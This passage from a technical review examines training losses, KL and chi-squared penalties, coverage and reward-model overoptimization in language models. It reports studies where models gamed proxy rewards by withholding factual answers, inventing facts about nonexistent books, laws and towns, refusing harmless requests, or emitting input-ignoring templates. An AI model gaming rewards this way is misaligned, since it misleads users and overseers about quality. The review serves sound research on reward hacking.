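$$R=d\,(k_1-k_2\,d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where $k_1$ and $k_2$ depend on the proxy. The curve peaks at $d=k_1/2k_2$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, so the whole benefit is gone at four times the KL divergence of the peak. The researchers chose this formula after experiments with up to 1,000 samples per prompt, and it correctly predicted the results with 60,000. Selection on that scale moves the model about 10 nats from its starting point, since best-of-N has a KL divergence of about $\ln N-(N-1)/N$.

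For reinforcement learning, the last $d$ in the formula becomes $\ln d$. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model.

Gao and colleagues found that a KL penalty let the model reach a higher proxy score at a given distance from the base model but did not improve true quality at that distance. In effect, the penalty acted like early stopping, although they cautioned that this result might depend on their training settings.

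Wang and colleagues got a milder result. They used two larger reward models as the standard of true quality and trained language models with 1 to 2 billion parameters against smaller proxies. Between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in quality. However, quality leveled off and ended no more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. They attribute this to the KL penalty.

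The averages again did not show large changes in behavior. One proxy favored displays of diligence over answers, and two language models trained against it learned to explain how to look up a fact instead of stating it. The share of factual questions they left unanswered rose from 10% to 67% in one model and from 21% to 98% in the other. A second proxy favored confident detail, and models trained against it invented facts about nonexistent books, laws and towns in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% and 95%.

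The rise from 21% to 98% multiplies the odds by 184, or 5.2 nats. The same factor would raise a 1-in-10,000 behavior to only 1.8%. These behaviors were already common before training, so the experiment is better evidence of amplification in general than of amplification of very rare behaviors.

Quality can decline as optimization continues. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) trained a proxy to predict an expert model's numerical scores and updated it repeatedly. Reinforcement learning over-optimized the proxy within 200 steps of each update.

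More preference data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived an upper limit on the gain in true quality:

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2sM)\}}$$

Here $K$ is the permitted KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons behind the reward model, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality, and $s$ is the share of all possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the second term, moving further from the base model cannot raise the limit. Collecting 100 times as many comparisons justifies about 4.6 more nats of KL divergence. In best-of-N selection, this increase corresponds to drawing 100 times as many samples, enough to reach responses 100 times rarer.

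They tested the formula with up to 300,000 comparisons and up to 8,192 responses per prompt, using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the standard. The highest quality reached grew roughly with the square root of $\ln M$, although $\ln M$ itself fitted nearly as well. Combining several reward models also reduces the exploitation of reward errors but doesn't eliminate it, according to earlier work reviewed in *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026).

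### Rewards with extreme errors

A KL penalty can fail completely if the reward is sometimes wrong by an enormous amount. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that a base model's response earns a reward above $t$ is $1/t^2$, so that one response in a trillion scores above a million. A tuned model that gives such responses once in 100,000 tries gains at least 10 units of average reward. Its KL divergence from the base model is under 0.0002 nats, because it almost always behaves as before. With a higher threshold, the same gain requires even less divergence. If those high scores are errors, the tuned model's average reward can be very high even though it is no more useful than the base model.

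If the tail is light instead, for example if the chance of a reward above $t$ is $e^{-t}$, the same gain of 10 units requires close to 10 nats at any high threshold. Kwa and colleagues also proved that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises quality without limit.

In tests, two open reward models were consistent with light tails. The best string found in a search for token sequences with unusually high rewards had a log probability of about −1,340 nats under the base chat model. Producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.4 nats from that model and raise the average reward by only about 0.02. In this case, the string's low probability did protect against optimization making it common, because the string was improbable at almost every token.

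These results are reassuring about the two reward models, though the researchers expect real errors to depend on quality and warn that future rewards may have heavier tails. A developer can rule out the extreme case by capping the reward. KL penalties would still have other weaknesses, including one that a theorem by Cohen and colleagues describes for situations without precedent in the training data.

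### Penalties that grow with rarity

The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the ratio $\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)$, so it rises slowly even when a rare response becomes thousands of times more likely. The chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y\frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_0(y)}-1$$

Some authors define it as half this amount. The next table compares the penalty for raising one response's probability to 50% while the other probabilities shrink in proportion.

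| Base probability | Samples needed in best-of-N | Reward lead needed under a KL penalty | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 69 | $4.6\beta$ | 1.6 | 24 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 6,900 | $9.2\beta$ | 3.9 | 2,500 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 690,000 | $13.8\beta$ | 6.2 | 250,000 |
| 0 | impossible | impossible | infinite | infinite |

There is a statistical reason to care about the ratio. A reward model usually learns from responses that the base model wrote, so it has seen little or nothing of the responses that the base model rarely writes. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, build on an inequality that links the two. If $e(y)$ is the reward model's error, then

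$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|e|\le\sqrt{(1+\chi^2)\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[e^2]}$$

If a model raises the probability of a response from 1 in 10,000 to 50%, the factor $1+\chi^2$ is about 2,500. The average error on its responses can therefore be up to 50 times the root-mean-square error on the base model's responses. The KL divergence is only 3.9 nats, which gives little indication that the error could be this much larger.

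Huang and colleagues applied the idea with a small change to direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses and is designed to reach the same optimum as maximizing reward with a KL penalty. They replaced DPO's $\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$ with $\pi/\pi_0+\ln(\pi/\pi_0)$, which adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. At the new optimum, a reward lead of $9.2\beta$ raises the probability of a 1-in-10,000 response to about 0.08%, compared with 50% under the KL penalty alone. Reaching 50% would require a lead of about $5{,}000\beta$.

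The comparison of the two methods used a summarization task and a model with a billion parameters. GPT-4o judged how often each method's summaries beat a baseline.

| Penalty weight $\beta$ | Passes through the data | Chi-squared method | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
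| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

With the usual DPO settings (first row), the difference between the methods is within the margin of error. DPO deteriorates with longer training and gets much worse under the weaker penalty, while the chi-squared method holds up much better. The same $\beta$ does not give the two methods equally strong penalties, because the chi-squared method adds a second penalty to the one DPO uses. The results are therefore better evidence that the chi-squared method tolerates poor settings than that it produces better summaries when both methods are well tuned.

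The added protection has the same drawback as the local losses in the previous section. It holds back a correct but unusual answer as strongly as an equally rare bad one.

### Entropy bonuses

Some training methods are designed to move probability into the tail. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers tends to narrow a model to a few ways of solving them. To keep the model exploring, developers sometimes add a bonus for entropy, $H=-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i$, which is highest when all tokens are equally likely.

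Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Correlation-Aware Exploration for Long-Trace Reasoning*, argue that this entropy bonus works poorly with large vocabularies. The derivative of entropy with respect to a token's probability is $-(1+\ln p_i)$, which is largest for the rarest tokens. In Qwen2.5-7B, which has a vocabulary of 152,064 tokens, fewer than five tokens on average have a probability above one in a million. This derivative is therefore large for almost the entire vocabulary, and the bonus applies it at every token of a solution, which may be thousands of tokens long.

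Hu and colleagues caution that this factor describes pressure on the probabilities and that the actual parameter update involves more. The difference is large. Differentiating through the softmax gives an upward push on logit $i$ of

$$p_i\Big(\ln\frac1{p_i}-H\Big)$$

and the leading $p_i$ makes the push on a rare token small. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of about 0.9 and 0.1, and 150,000 others have one in a billion each. The push on the second token is about 0.2, while the pushes on all 150,000 tail tokens add up to about 0.003. At first, the bonus mostly evens out the leading tokens.

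Apart from a constant, an entropy bonus with weight $\lambda$ is a KL penalty toward a uniform distribution, so it can enlarge the tail as training approaches its optimum. If nothing else holds the model near its base, the optimal distribution for a single token choice is proportional to $e^{r/\lambda}$, where $r$ is the token's reward, and no longer depends on the base model's knowledge of which tokens are junk. The right token then needs a reward lead of $16.5\lambda$ to keep 152,063 wrong tokens to a combined probability of 1%, which is a lead of 0.83 when $\lambda=0.05$. If a correct solution earns a reward of 1, few single tokens in a long solution make that much difference. Hu and colleagues found that a bonus of this weight destabilized training and could drive the model toward a uniform distribution.

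Small probabilities of junk add up over long outputs. If a model puts 0.1% of its probability on junk tokens at each position, a 1,000-token output has a 63% chance of containing at least one, by the same formula as for best-of-N selection. The model then conditions everything it writes afterward on that token.

Their alternative adds a random number to half of the prompts during training. It rewards the model for being confident on those prompts and keeps an entropy bonus at half weight on the prompts without a number. This is meant to produce different whole solutions instead of randomness at each token. Across four models, average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was 0.2 to 4.0 percentage points higher than with the same training and no bonus.

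## The case for keeping the log loss

Defenders of the log loss value a wide tail because selection and reinforcement learning can make a rare correct proof common, but only if the base model sometimes writes it. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes a similar, prominent view of reasoning models, in which reinforcement learning mostly raises the probability of successful behavior the base model already has.

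*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a direct test with sparse rewards, which give a model no partial credit. A model that had already learned the correct derivation quickly reached about 85% accuracy. The base model stalled near 10% because it rarely wrote the complete derivation and so had almost no successes to learn from.

### Measuring coverage

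Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, proposed a measure of how well a model keeps good responses within reach. Let $q$ be the distribution of responses in the training data and $p$ the model's distribution. The coverage profile at scale $N$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N=\Pr_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{q(y\mid x)}{p(y\mid x)}\ge N\right]$$

where $x$ is a prompt and $y$ a response from the data. It is the share of real responses that the model makes at least $N$ times too rare, so lower values are better.

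When the reward is correct, this quantity largely determines whether best-of-N selection works. Suppose a reference system always answers a prompt correctly, and a share $c$ of its responses are at least $M$ times less likely under the model than under the reference. The model gives each remaining response more than $1/M$ of its reference probability. One sample therefore succeeds with probability at least $(1-c)/M$, and the chance that $N$ samples all fail is at most $e^{-N(1-c)/M}$.

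The general result averages over prompts and allows for a reference system that sometimes fails. If $\mathrm{Cov}_M$ is at most one half, $2M\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ samples bring the success rate to within $\mathrm{Cov}_M+\varepsilon$ of the reference system's. With $M=100$, a coverage profile of 5% and $\varepsilon=1\%$, 921 samples bring it within 6 percentage points. The 5% stays in the bound because the missing responses may all belong to a few prompts on which the model almost never succeeds.

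Poor coverage, in turn, guarantees that selection fails on some task. Suppose the correct responses are exactly those that are at least $2N$ times less likely under the model than under the reference system. The reference system then succeeds with probability $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}$, while each of the model's $N$ samples is correct with probability at most $\mathrm{Cov}_{2N}/(2N)$. The chance that at least one of the $N$ samples is correct is therefore at most half the reference system's success rate.

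These results help only if the corpus contains good responses. If 10% of the corpus's responses to a task are correct, a coverage profile of 5% relative to the corpus could mean a 50% failure rate on the task.

### How the log loss produces coverage

The excess log loss, or KL divergence, is the average of $\ln(q/p)$ over real responses. The coverage profile is the share of responses for which the same log ratio is at least $\ln N$. A low average limits that share:

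$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\le\frac{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)}{\ln(N/e)}\qquad\text{for }N>e$$

To derive this, let $r=q/p$ and write the divergence as the sum of $p\,(r\ln r-r+1)$ over all responses. No term is negative, and responses with $r\ge N$ contribute at least $\ln N-1$ per unit of true probability.

For a divergence of 2 nats and $N=1{,}000$, the limit is $2/5.9$, or 34%. Lowering it to 5% would take an $N$ of about $6\times10^{17}$. The limit is looser for long texts because the divergence adds up over tokens. A divergence of 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens, which puts the limit at $N=1{,}000$ above 100% and makes it useless.

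Chen and colleagues' main theorem gives a better guarantee for models trained with the log loss. A small example shows why a better guarantee is possible. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and the corpus contains 1,000 observations. There is a 37% chance that the event never occurs in the corpus, in which case the training log loss is lowest when the model assigns the event zero probability. The excess loss is then infinite, but the coverage profile is only 0.1% at every $N$, because the missed event has a true probability of 0.1%.

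In general, suppose the class of models under consideration contains the true distribution. Up to constants and small terms, the model with the lowest log loss on $n$ training sequences satisfies

$$\mathrm{Cov}_N\lesssim\frac{1}{\ln N}\cdot\frac{\ln K_{\text{fine}}}{n}+\frac{\ln K_{\text{coarse}}}{n}$$

Here $K_{\text{fine}}$ is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class closely. $K_{\text{coarse}}$ is the smaller number needed if the approximation is allowed to be off by a factor that grows with $N$. The formula has no separate term for sequence length, and its first part shrinks as $N$ grows. Chen and colleagues summarize this as coverage generalizing faster than cross-entropy.

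The proof depends on the logarithm. If a model gives a training example $1/N$ of its true probability, the loss on that example is $\ln N$ nats higher than under the true distribution. A model that misses many examples therefore has a higher training loss than the true distribution, so it cannot minimize the loss. Under a bounded loss such as Brier, the penalty cannot keep growing with $N$. The log loss also tends to do better than the alternatives when a model trains from scratch, as the next section describes.

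The theorem describes the exact minimum of the training loss, which real training may not reach. For a simplified class of language models, Chen and colleagues prove that a single pass of ordinary gradient descent through the data can produce a model whose coverage profile worsens in proportion to sequence length. Normalizing the size of each gradient removes this dependence.

### When the loss improves and coverage worsens

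Lower log loss does not always mean better coverage. Chen and colleagues trained small language models to write paths through layered graphs. Each graph had four valid paths, but the training data used only one of them. That path followed one rule in 90% of the graphs and the opposite rule in the other 10%. The model could tell which rule applied only by computing a feature of the graph that was too hard for it to learn during fine-tuning. Over 50,000 training steps, the KL divergence kept falling, but the coverage profile improved at first and then worsened as the model increasingly followed the majority rule.

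A simplified calculation reproduces the effect. Suppose the model cannot tell the two kinds of graph apart and splits its probability between the two candidate paths.

| Probability of majority and minority paths | KL divergence | $\mathrm{Cov}_8$ | Success with 1 sample | Success with 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.33 | 10% | 82% | 95.7% |
| 50% and 50% | 0.69 | 0% | 50% | 99.6% |

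The 90/10 model is the better forecaster, and the log loss correctly ranks it higher, but the even model is more useful to someone who can draw eight samples and check them.

One remedy leaves training unchanged and selects among checkpoints, the versions of a model saved during training. Chen and colleagues compare each checkpoint with every other one and count the held-out examples to which the other gives at least $N$ times more probability. They keep the checkpoint whose highest count is lowest. In the graph task, checkpoints chosen this way did better under repeated sampling than the one with the lowest KL divergence.

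In *TailSFT*, Malladi, Jelassi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned with the log loss but skipped, in each batch, the examples whose loss had fallen most since fine-tuning began. Training then concentrated on responses to which the model still assigned low probability. They tested the method on OLMo-3 7B, an open language model, and measured coverage by pass@16, the share of problems for which at least one of 16 samples is correct.

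On one programming benchmark, pass@16 rose from 74.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 78.8%, while single-sample accuracy fell from 53.0% to 51.4%. The largest pass@16 gains were 16.8 percentage points in programming and 3.1 in mathematics, though one mathematics benchmark showed no gain. After reinforcement learning, single-sample accuracy was up to 3.9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. These results favor a modified version of the defenders' position, in which developers keep the logarithm's large gradients on missed examples but stop training on examples the model has already learned.

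### Widening a model where data are sparse

In *Posterior Behavioral Cloning*, Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues (2025) train a model to spread its probability over more actions, mainly where it has little data. They work with robots that learn by behavioral cloning, in which a network imitates the actions in human demonstrations. The resulting policy assigns a probability to each action in each situation.

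The simplest policy copies the observed action frequencies, which also minimizes the log loss on the demonstrations. It gives zero probability to any action the demonstrator didn't take in a given situation. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that this makes some tasks impossible to learn well from a small set of demonstrations. Half the time, no policy limited to the observed actions comes close to the demonstrator, and reinforcement learning that relies on running the copied policy cannot discover the missing actions.

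Adding random actions everywhere gives every action a nonzero probability, but it also disrupts the robot in situations it has mastered. To perform as well as ordinary cloning, the policy can include only a little of this noise, and less as the number of demonstrations grows. Finding a missing action can therefore take very many attempts.

Their alternative averages over all the demonstrator policies that could have produced the data, weighted by how well each explains it. If every policy was equally plausible beforehand, an action seen $n_a$ times in $n$ visits to a situation, with $A$ possible actions, gets probability

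$$\frac{n_a+1}{n+A}$$

Suppose a demonstrator faced the same situation twice, with ten possible actions, and chose the same action both times. Ordinary cloning gives that action a probability of 100%, while the formula gives it 25% and each of the others 8.3%. The formula's distribution narrows as evidence accumulates, so after 1,000 identical choices it gives the observed action 99.1% and each of the others 0.1%.

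The full method mixes a small amount of this distribution into the ordinary cloned policy. Wagenmaker and colleagues prove that the mixture has the same performance guarantee as ordinary cloning. For most rare actions, the mixture needs roughly $A+H$ times as many samples as the demonstrator to produce the action, where $H$ is the number of steps in the task. They also prove that no method with the same performance guarantee can reduce this factor much below $A$.

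Real robots move continuously, so counting is impossible. Instead, the method trains a group of networks on random resamples of the demonstrations and measures how much their predictions disagree in each situation. It then adds noise of that size to the demonstrated actions and trains the robot's policy on the result.

In one test, they tried to improve the policy further with a form of best-of-N selection. The robot first made 2,000 practice attempts, and a second network learned from them to estimate the value of each action. The robot then sampled several actions at every step and took the one with the highest estimated value. Average success rates on 16 simulated household tasks were as follows.

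| Training method | Before selection | With selection |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cloning | 22.2% | 36.3% |
| Equal noise everywhere | 20.9% | 47.6% |
| Posterior cloning | 23.5% | 63.4% |

The gains were smaller on some other simulated tasks, including one where the success rate with selection rose from 54.4% to 56.8%. With selection, a real robot arm trained on ten demonstrations of putting toy corn in a pot succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts after posterior cloning and 5 of 20 after ordinary cloning.

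A further test, on a simulated lifting task, examined whether breadth helps in the practice attempts or in the actions proposed afterward. The researchers used a separate policy for each role. With ordinary cloning in both, the success rate was 68%. Using posterior cloning only to propose actions raised it to 83%, while using it only for the practice attempts lowered it to 29%, so the advantage came from having better actions to choose from.

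This is strong evidence for combining breadth with selection. It is weaker evidence for the log loss, because the log loss alone fits the observed frequencies without adding an allowance for uncertainty. Wagenmaker and colleagues leave open whether their method would help language models.

### Errors over long sequences

In theory, compounding errors are less of a problem for next-token training with the log loss than critics often suggest, at least when the model class contains the true distribution. The criticism is that errors compound as small probabilities of junk add up over a long output.

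Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, start from a theorem that Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024. It measures error by the squared Hellinger distance, $\sum_y(\sqrt{p(y)}-\sqrt{q(y)})^2$, taken over whole sequences. If one of $K$ candidate models is the truth, the candidate with the lowest log loss on $n$ sequences has a squared distance of at most

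$$\frac{2\ln(K/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. With a million candidates, 100,000 sequences and $\delta=1\%$, the limit is 0.00037. The distance itself is then at most 0.019, and so is the loss of average quality on any scale from 0 to 1. This holds whether the sequences have ten tokens or ten thousand.

The guarantee fails when no candidate is exactly right, which is the realistic case for text. Rohatgi and colleagues give examples in which the best candidate has a squared distance of $\varepsilon^2$, but log-loss training selects one whose squared distance is of order $\varepsilon^2H$, where $H$ is now the sequence length. If $\varepsilon^2$ is 0.0001 and sequences have 1,000 tokens, the selected model's squared distance is of order 0.1. The worst cases occur when a nearly perfect model gives zero probability to one token in the data. Its log loss is then infinite,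 so training selects a much worse model instead.

Switching to another token-level loss wouldn't solve the length problem. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that adds up separate losses for each token, including token-by-token versions of the Brier and spherical scores, can amplify error in proportion to sequence length. Their proof uses models that, unlike real language models, share no parameters between positions, and an example in which the best candidate's error is exponentially small. The $\rho$-estimator avoids the amplification by comparing pairs of models on whole sequences and limiting how much any one sequence can count, but it is impractical to compute for large classes of models.

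Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, revised this account by measuring error with the KL divergence over whole sequences, which is the quantity that log-loss training minimizes. They assume that the true token probabilities never exceed the model's by more than a fixed factor. Apart from a term due to limited data, the trained model's divergence is then at most a constant times that of the best candidate, regardless of sequence length. The results differ because KL divergence over a sequence is exactly the sum of the expected divergences at each token. Hellinger distance has no such exact rule, and converting between tokens and sequences can introduce a factor of $H$.

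| Error measure | Amplification when no candidate is exact | Error from limited data, with parameters shared across positions |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Hellinger | proportional to length | independent of length |
| KL divergence | constant | proportional to length |

Xu and colleagues prove that the length dependence in the lower right cell is unavoidable. They prefer to have it there because more data can reduce that error but cannot fix an inadequate model class. They conclude that the amplification comes from the choice of metric.

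That conclusion answers only part of the criticism. A constant multiple of the best candidate's divergence can still be large, because this divergence usually grows with length. The standard inequality bounds the loss of quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, by $\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}/2}$, which guarantees nothing once the KL divergence reaches 2 nats.

Coverage can remain good even as the KL divergence grows. In another graph experiment, Chen and colleagues trained models on paths with 8, 16 and 24 intermediate steps. The final KL divergence grew in proportion to path length, but the coverage profile did not. About 94% of the graphs were easy, and most of the rest were too hard to learn. With longer paths, each failure on a hard graph added more nats to the divergence, but the share of graphs on which the model failed stayed the same.

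### Breadth also covers bad responses

The main objection to this defense is that the coverage profile measures only what a model leaves out. A model could put 90% of its probability on bad responses and divide the rest correctly among good ones. Every good response would be ten times too rare, so the coverage profile would be zero at any $N$ above 10. A low coverage profile therefore doesn't rule out bad responses in the tail, which later optimization can also make common.

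Defenders reply that if a verified reward, such as a proof checker or a program's tests, can recognize success, junk increases the number of samples needed but doesn't end up in the output. The model in the example would need about ten times as many samples as a model without junk, but best-of-N selection would return a correct response whenever it found one. However, the check must cover everything that matters. A test of the final answer alone also accepts a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

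Reinforcement learning with verified rewards does not always preserve coverage either. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared models before and after training on mathematics problems. On a 30-question competition, the number of questions that repeated sampling could solve rose from 23 to 25 for a Qwen model but fell from 20 to 18 for a Gemma model. These counts may miss questions that a model can solve only rarely, because even after 1,024 failures in a row, its chance of success on a question could plausibly be as high as 0.29%.

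The reply is weaker when the reward is a proxy. *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that training with imperfect rewards led to failures, including refusing harmless requests and producing high-scoring templates that ignored the input. The proxy reward rose mostly on responses that a more reliable judge rejected.

With a limited number of samples, a proxy can still work well. In *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, Sriraman and Block (2026) judge a selection method by its win rate, the share of comparisons in which the selected response beats a fresh sample from the original model. They judge a reward model by how often it misranks pairs of the original model's responses. By these standards, best-of-N selection is optimal if the developer chooses $N$ well, but it can still exploit reward errors when $N$ is too large.

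A reward model can rank nearly all pairs of responses correctly and still fail when used to select the best one. Suppose it ranks every response correctly except the worst 0.1%, which it places at the top. It misranks only about 0.2% of random pairs, but best-of-1,000 selection usually returns one of those worst responses.

Sriraman and Block propose a variant that penalizes making any response more than $M$ times as likely as it was under the original model. They prove that its performance does not decline as the number of samples grows. With $M=10$ and a strict penalty, the bad responses in the example would make up at most about 1% of the output. Like the chi-squared penalty, this variant limits equally rare correct responses too, so a developer who relies on a proxy gives up some of the benefit of a wide tail.

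## The case for training with a different loss

Much of the theory behind the log loss assumes that some version of the model can match the true distribution. Advocates of other losses start from a model that is too simple for its data and so must fit part of the corpus badly. Under the log loss, a few very improbable observations can outweigh many small improvements on common ones.

### A limited model and a mixed corpus

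Haghtalab and colleagues illustrate the problem with a trigram model, which generates words one letter at a time, with each letter depending only on the previous two. Their corpus had 36,663 English words, weighted by their frequency in Project Gutenberg's books, and 16,409 French and German words, weighted equally. The foreign words had 12% of the total weight, so each had a probability of about 7 in a million.

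A trigram model has a single set of letter statistics for all three languages, so fitting the foreign words changes how it spells the English ones. The model with the lowest log loss put only 46% of its probability on the English words, which made up 88% of the corpus. The rest went to foreign words and to strings such as "brappost" and "itunge".

The researchers compared this model with one that concentrates on common words. They evaluated both by the log loss and by the log-log loss, $\ln\ln(1/p)$, which rises much more slowly as a word becomes less probable. For a word with a probability of one in a million, the log loss is 13.8 and the log-log loss is 2.6. At one in a trillion, they are 27.6 and 3.3.

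| | True distribution | Log-loss model | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability on the English words | 87.8% | 45.6% | 83.4% |
| Distinct English words in 10,000 samples | 2,497 | 815 | 957 |
| Log loss | 7.45 | 11.25 | 12.26 |
| Log-log loss | 1.91 | 2.22 | 2.18 |

The rival model has a worse log loss and a slightly better log-log loss, and its samples look much more like English. The researchers made it by fitting a trigram model with the ordinary log loss to a sharpened corpus, in which they had raised every word's probability to the power 1.4 and rescaled the results to sum to 1. An English word 1,000 times as common as a foreign one became about 16,000 times as common. The experiment therefore does not show that training with the log-log loss would produce the rival.

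The rival wrote English words almost twice as often as the log-loss model, but its 10,000 samples contained only 17% more distinct English words (see the row of distinct words), because sharpening made it mostly repeat the most common ones. The benefit of sharpening also depended on the share of foreign words in the corpus. When that share was below 5%, the foreign words did the log-loss model little harm, and when it was above 30%, the rival performed poorly too.

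### Making other local losses usable

The log-log loss is local, so by the uniqueness theorem it cannot be proper. As a word's probability $p$ approaches 1, $\ln(1/p)$ approaches zero, and its logarithm, which is the loss, falls without limit. A model can therefore reach an arbitrarily low average loss by becoming certain of a single word.

Haghtalab and colleagues asked what a loss needs besides propriety, and proposed three properties. A loss is strongly proper if predictions far from the truth always have a clearly worse expected loss. With $q$ as the true distribution and $p$ as the prediction, the excess loss must be at least

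$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big(\sum_i|p_i-q_i|\Big)^2$$

for some fixed $\beta>0$. The log loss satisfies this with $\beta=1$. If a model's probabilities differ from the true ones by 0.2 in total, its excess is at least 0.02 nats.

The Brier score fails this test when there are many outcomes, because it can be close to its optimum even when nearly all the probability is on wrong outcomes. Suppose that half of a 50,000-token vocabulary is correct, with every correct token equally likely, and a model spreads 1% of its probability evenly over the correct half and 99% evenly over the wrong half. The excess log loss is 4.6 nats, while the excess Brier loss is 0.00008.

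The second property, sample properness, requires the true distribution to have a better average loss than a model far from it, even on a modest sample. The third, concentration, requires a model's average loss on a modest sample to be close to its expected loss. The log loss has the second property but not the third. If a model gives zero probability to one of a million equally likely outcomes, its expected log loss is infinite, but a sample of 1,000 observations will almost certainly miss that outcome and give a finite average.

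No local loss can be proper and also have the second and third properties if every prediction is allowed. Haghtalab and colleagues therefore allow only calibrated predictions. They prove that, for these predictions, any local loss $f(1/p_i)$ is strictly proper if $f$ is increasing and strictly concave. The log-log and linear losses both meet these conditions.

The proof is short. Take a group of $k$ outcomes to which the model gives the same probability $t$. Calibration means that the group's true probability is $kt$. Within the group, the average of $1/q_i$, weighted by how often each outcome occurs, is

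$$\sum_i\frac{q_i}{kt}\cdot\frac{1}{q_i}=\frac1t$$

Within the group, the true distribution's expected loss is the average of $f(1/q_i)$, and the model's is $f(1/t)$. Because $f$ is concave, that average is at most $f(1/t)$, so the true distribution never does worse than the model.

The restriction excludes the predictions that minimize improper losses. In the earlier example of the local loss with $a=0.5$, the optimum is not calibrated because it gives 78.3% to a token that occurs 60% of the time. Calibration also limits how much a model can underestimate the probability of a rare outcome. With $N$ possible outcomes, a calibrated model gives each at least $1/N$ of its true probability, so the infinite losses disappear.

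Even among calibrated predictions, the losses differ in how many samples it takes to distinguish the true distribution from a distant one. The number can be proportional to $N$ under the linear loss but grows only with powers of $\ln N$ under the log-log loss. For a distant distribution, the log-log loss guarantees a smaller excess loss than the log loss does, by a factor of order $\ln N$, where $\ln N$ is about 11 for 50,000 tokens.

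Haghtalab and colleagues make a prediction approximately calibrated by grouping outcomes with similar predicted probabilities, estimating each group's true probability from samples, and rescaling the predictions. This procedure needs repeated samples from the same distribution, but a language model has a different distribution for every context, and most long contexts occur only once in a corpus. An unfamiliar input has no samples, so the procedure cannot enforce the approximate calibration that these guarantees require.

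A different loss can also penalize underestimating the tail more heavily than the log loss does. Haghtalab and colleagues construct a strictly proper example, $1/\sqrt{p_i}+\sum_j\sqrt{p_j}$. Giving a 1% event a probability of 0.01% adds 0.81 to the expected loss, ten times as much as giving a 0.01% event a probability of 1%. Under the log loss, the first error adds about four times as much as the second.

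### Brier and spherical training

Shao and colleagues carried out the first large test of the Brier and spherical scores as losses for language models. They began by training translation and summarization models from scratch. On all three datasets, models trained with the log loss learned fastest and gave the best final results, followed by those trained with the spherical score and then the Brier score.

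They suggest two reasons. The log loss has larger gradients early in training, when correct tokens still have tiny probabilities. They also used learning rates and other settings that earlier researchers had chosen for the log loss, which may have put the other losses at a disadvantage.

The other rules did better as a finishing step. On an English–German translation benchmark, Shao and colleagues switched from the log loss to one of these rules for the last quarter of training. The BLEU score rose from 27.61 with the log loss throughout to 28.01 with Brier and 28.07 with spherical. BLEU measures, on a scale from 0 to 100, how closely a translation's word sequences match a human reference.

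The gains were larger for LLaMA, a family of general language models. These models had already learned from a large corpus with the log loss, and the researchers fine-tuned them on 52,000 example instructions and responses, using each loss in turn.

| Fine-tuning loss | 7B, English–German | 7B, Chinese–English | 13B, English–German | 13B, Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 25.42 | 13.17 | 29.35 | 16.27 |
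| Brier | 29.15 | 17.75 | 29.54 | 19.99 |
| Spherical | 29.07 | 17.95 | 29.82 | 19.59 |

The English–German gain nearly disappeared in the larger model, but the Chinese–English gain remained. On a set of open-ended questions, the Brier and spherical models did better overall, especially at reasoning and extracting information, but the log-loss model did better at writing and role play.

These translations provide little evidence about the tail because the researchers produced them by beam search, which keeps only the few partial translations with the highest total log probability at each step (four in the LLaMA tests). A junk token with a probability of one in a million almost never survives. Moving a few percent of probability into or out of the tail would rarely change the output, as long as the leading continuations kept their order.

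The smaller English–German model gives the more informative result. As Brier or spherical training continued, the Brier and spherical scores both improved, but the log score on test sentences fell sharply. A small change in the tail can produce this pattern. If one correct token in a hundred drops from a probability of 1% to one in a million, the average log loss rises by 0.09 nats per token, while the average Brier loss rises by only about 0.0002. The fall in the log score therefore suggests that some correct but unlikely words became much less likely, which is the loss of coverage that defenders of the log loss fear, but it doesn't show whether junk became more or less likely.

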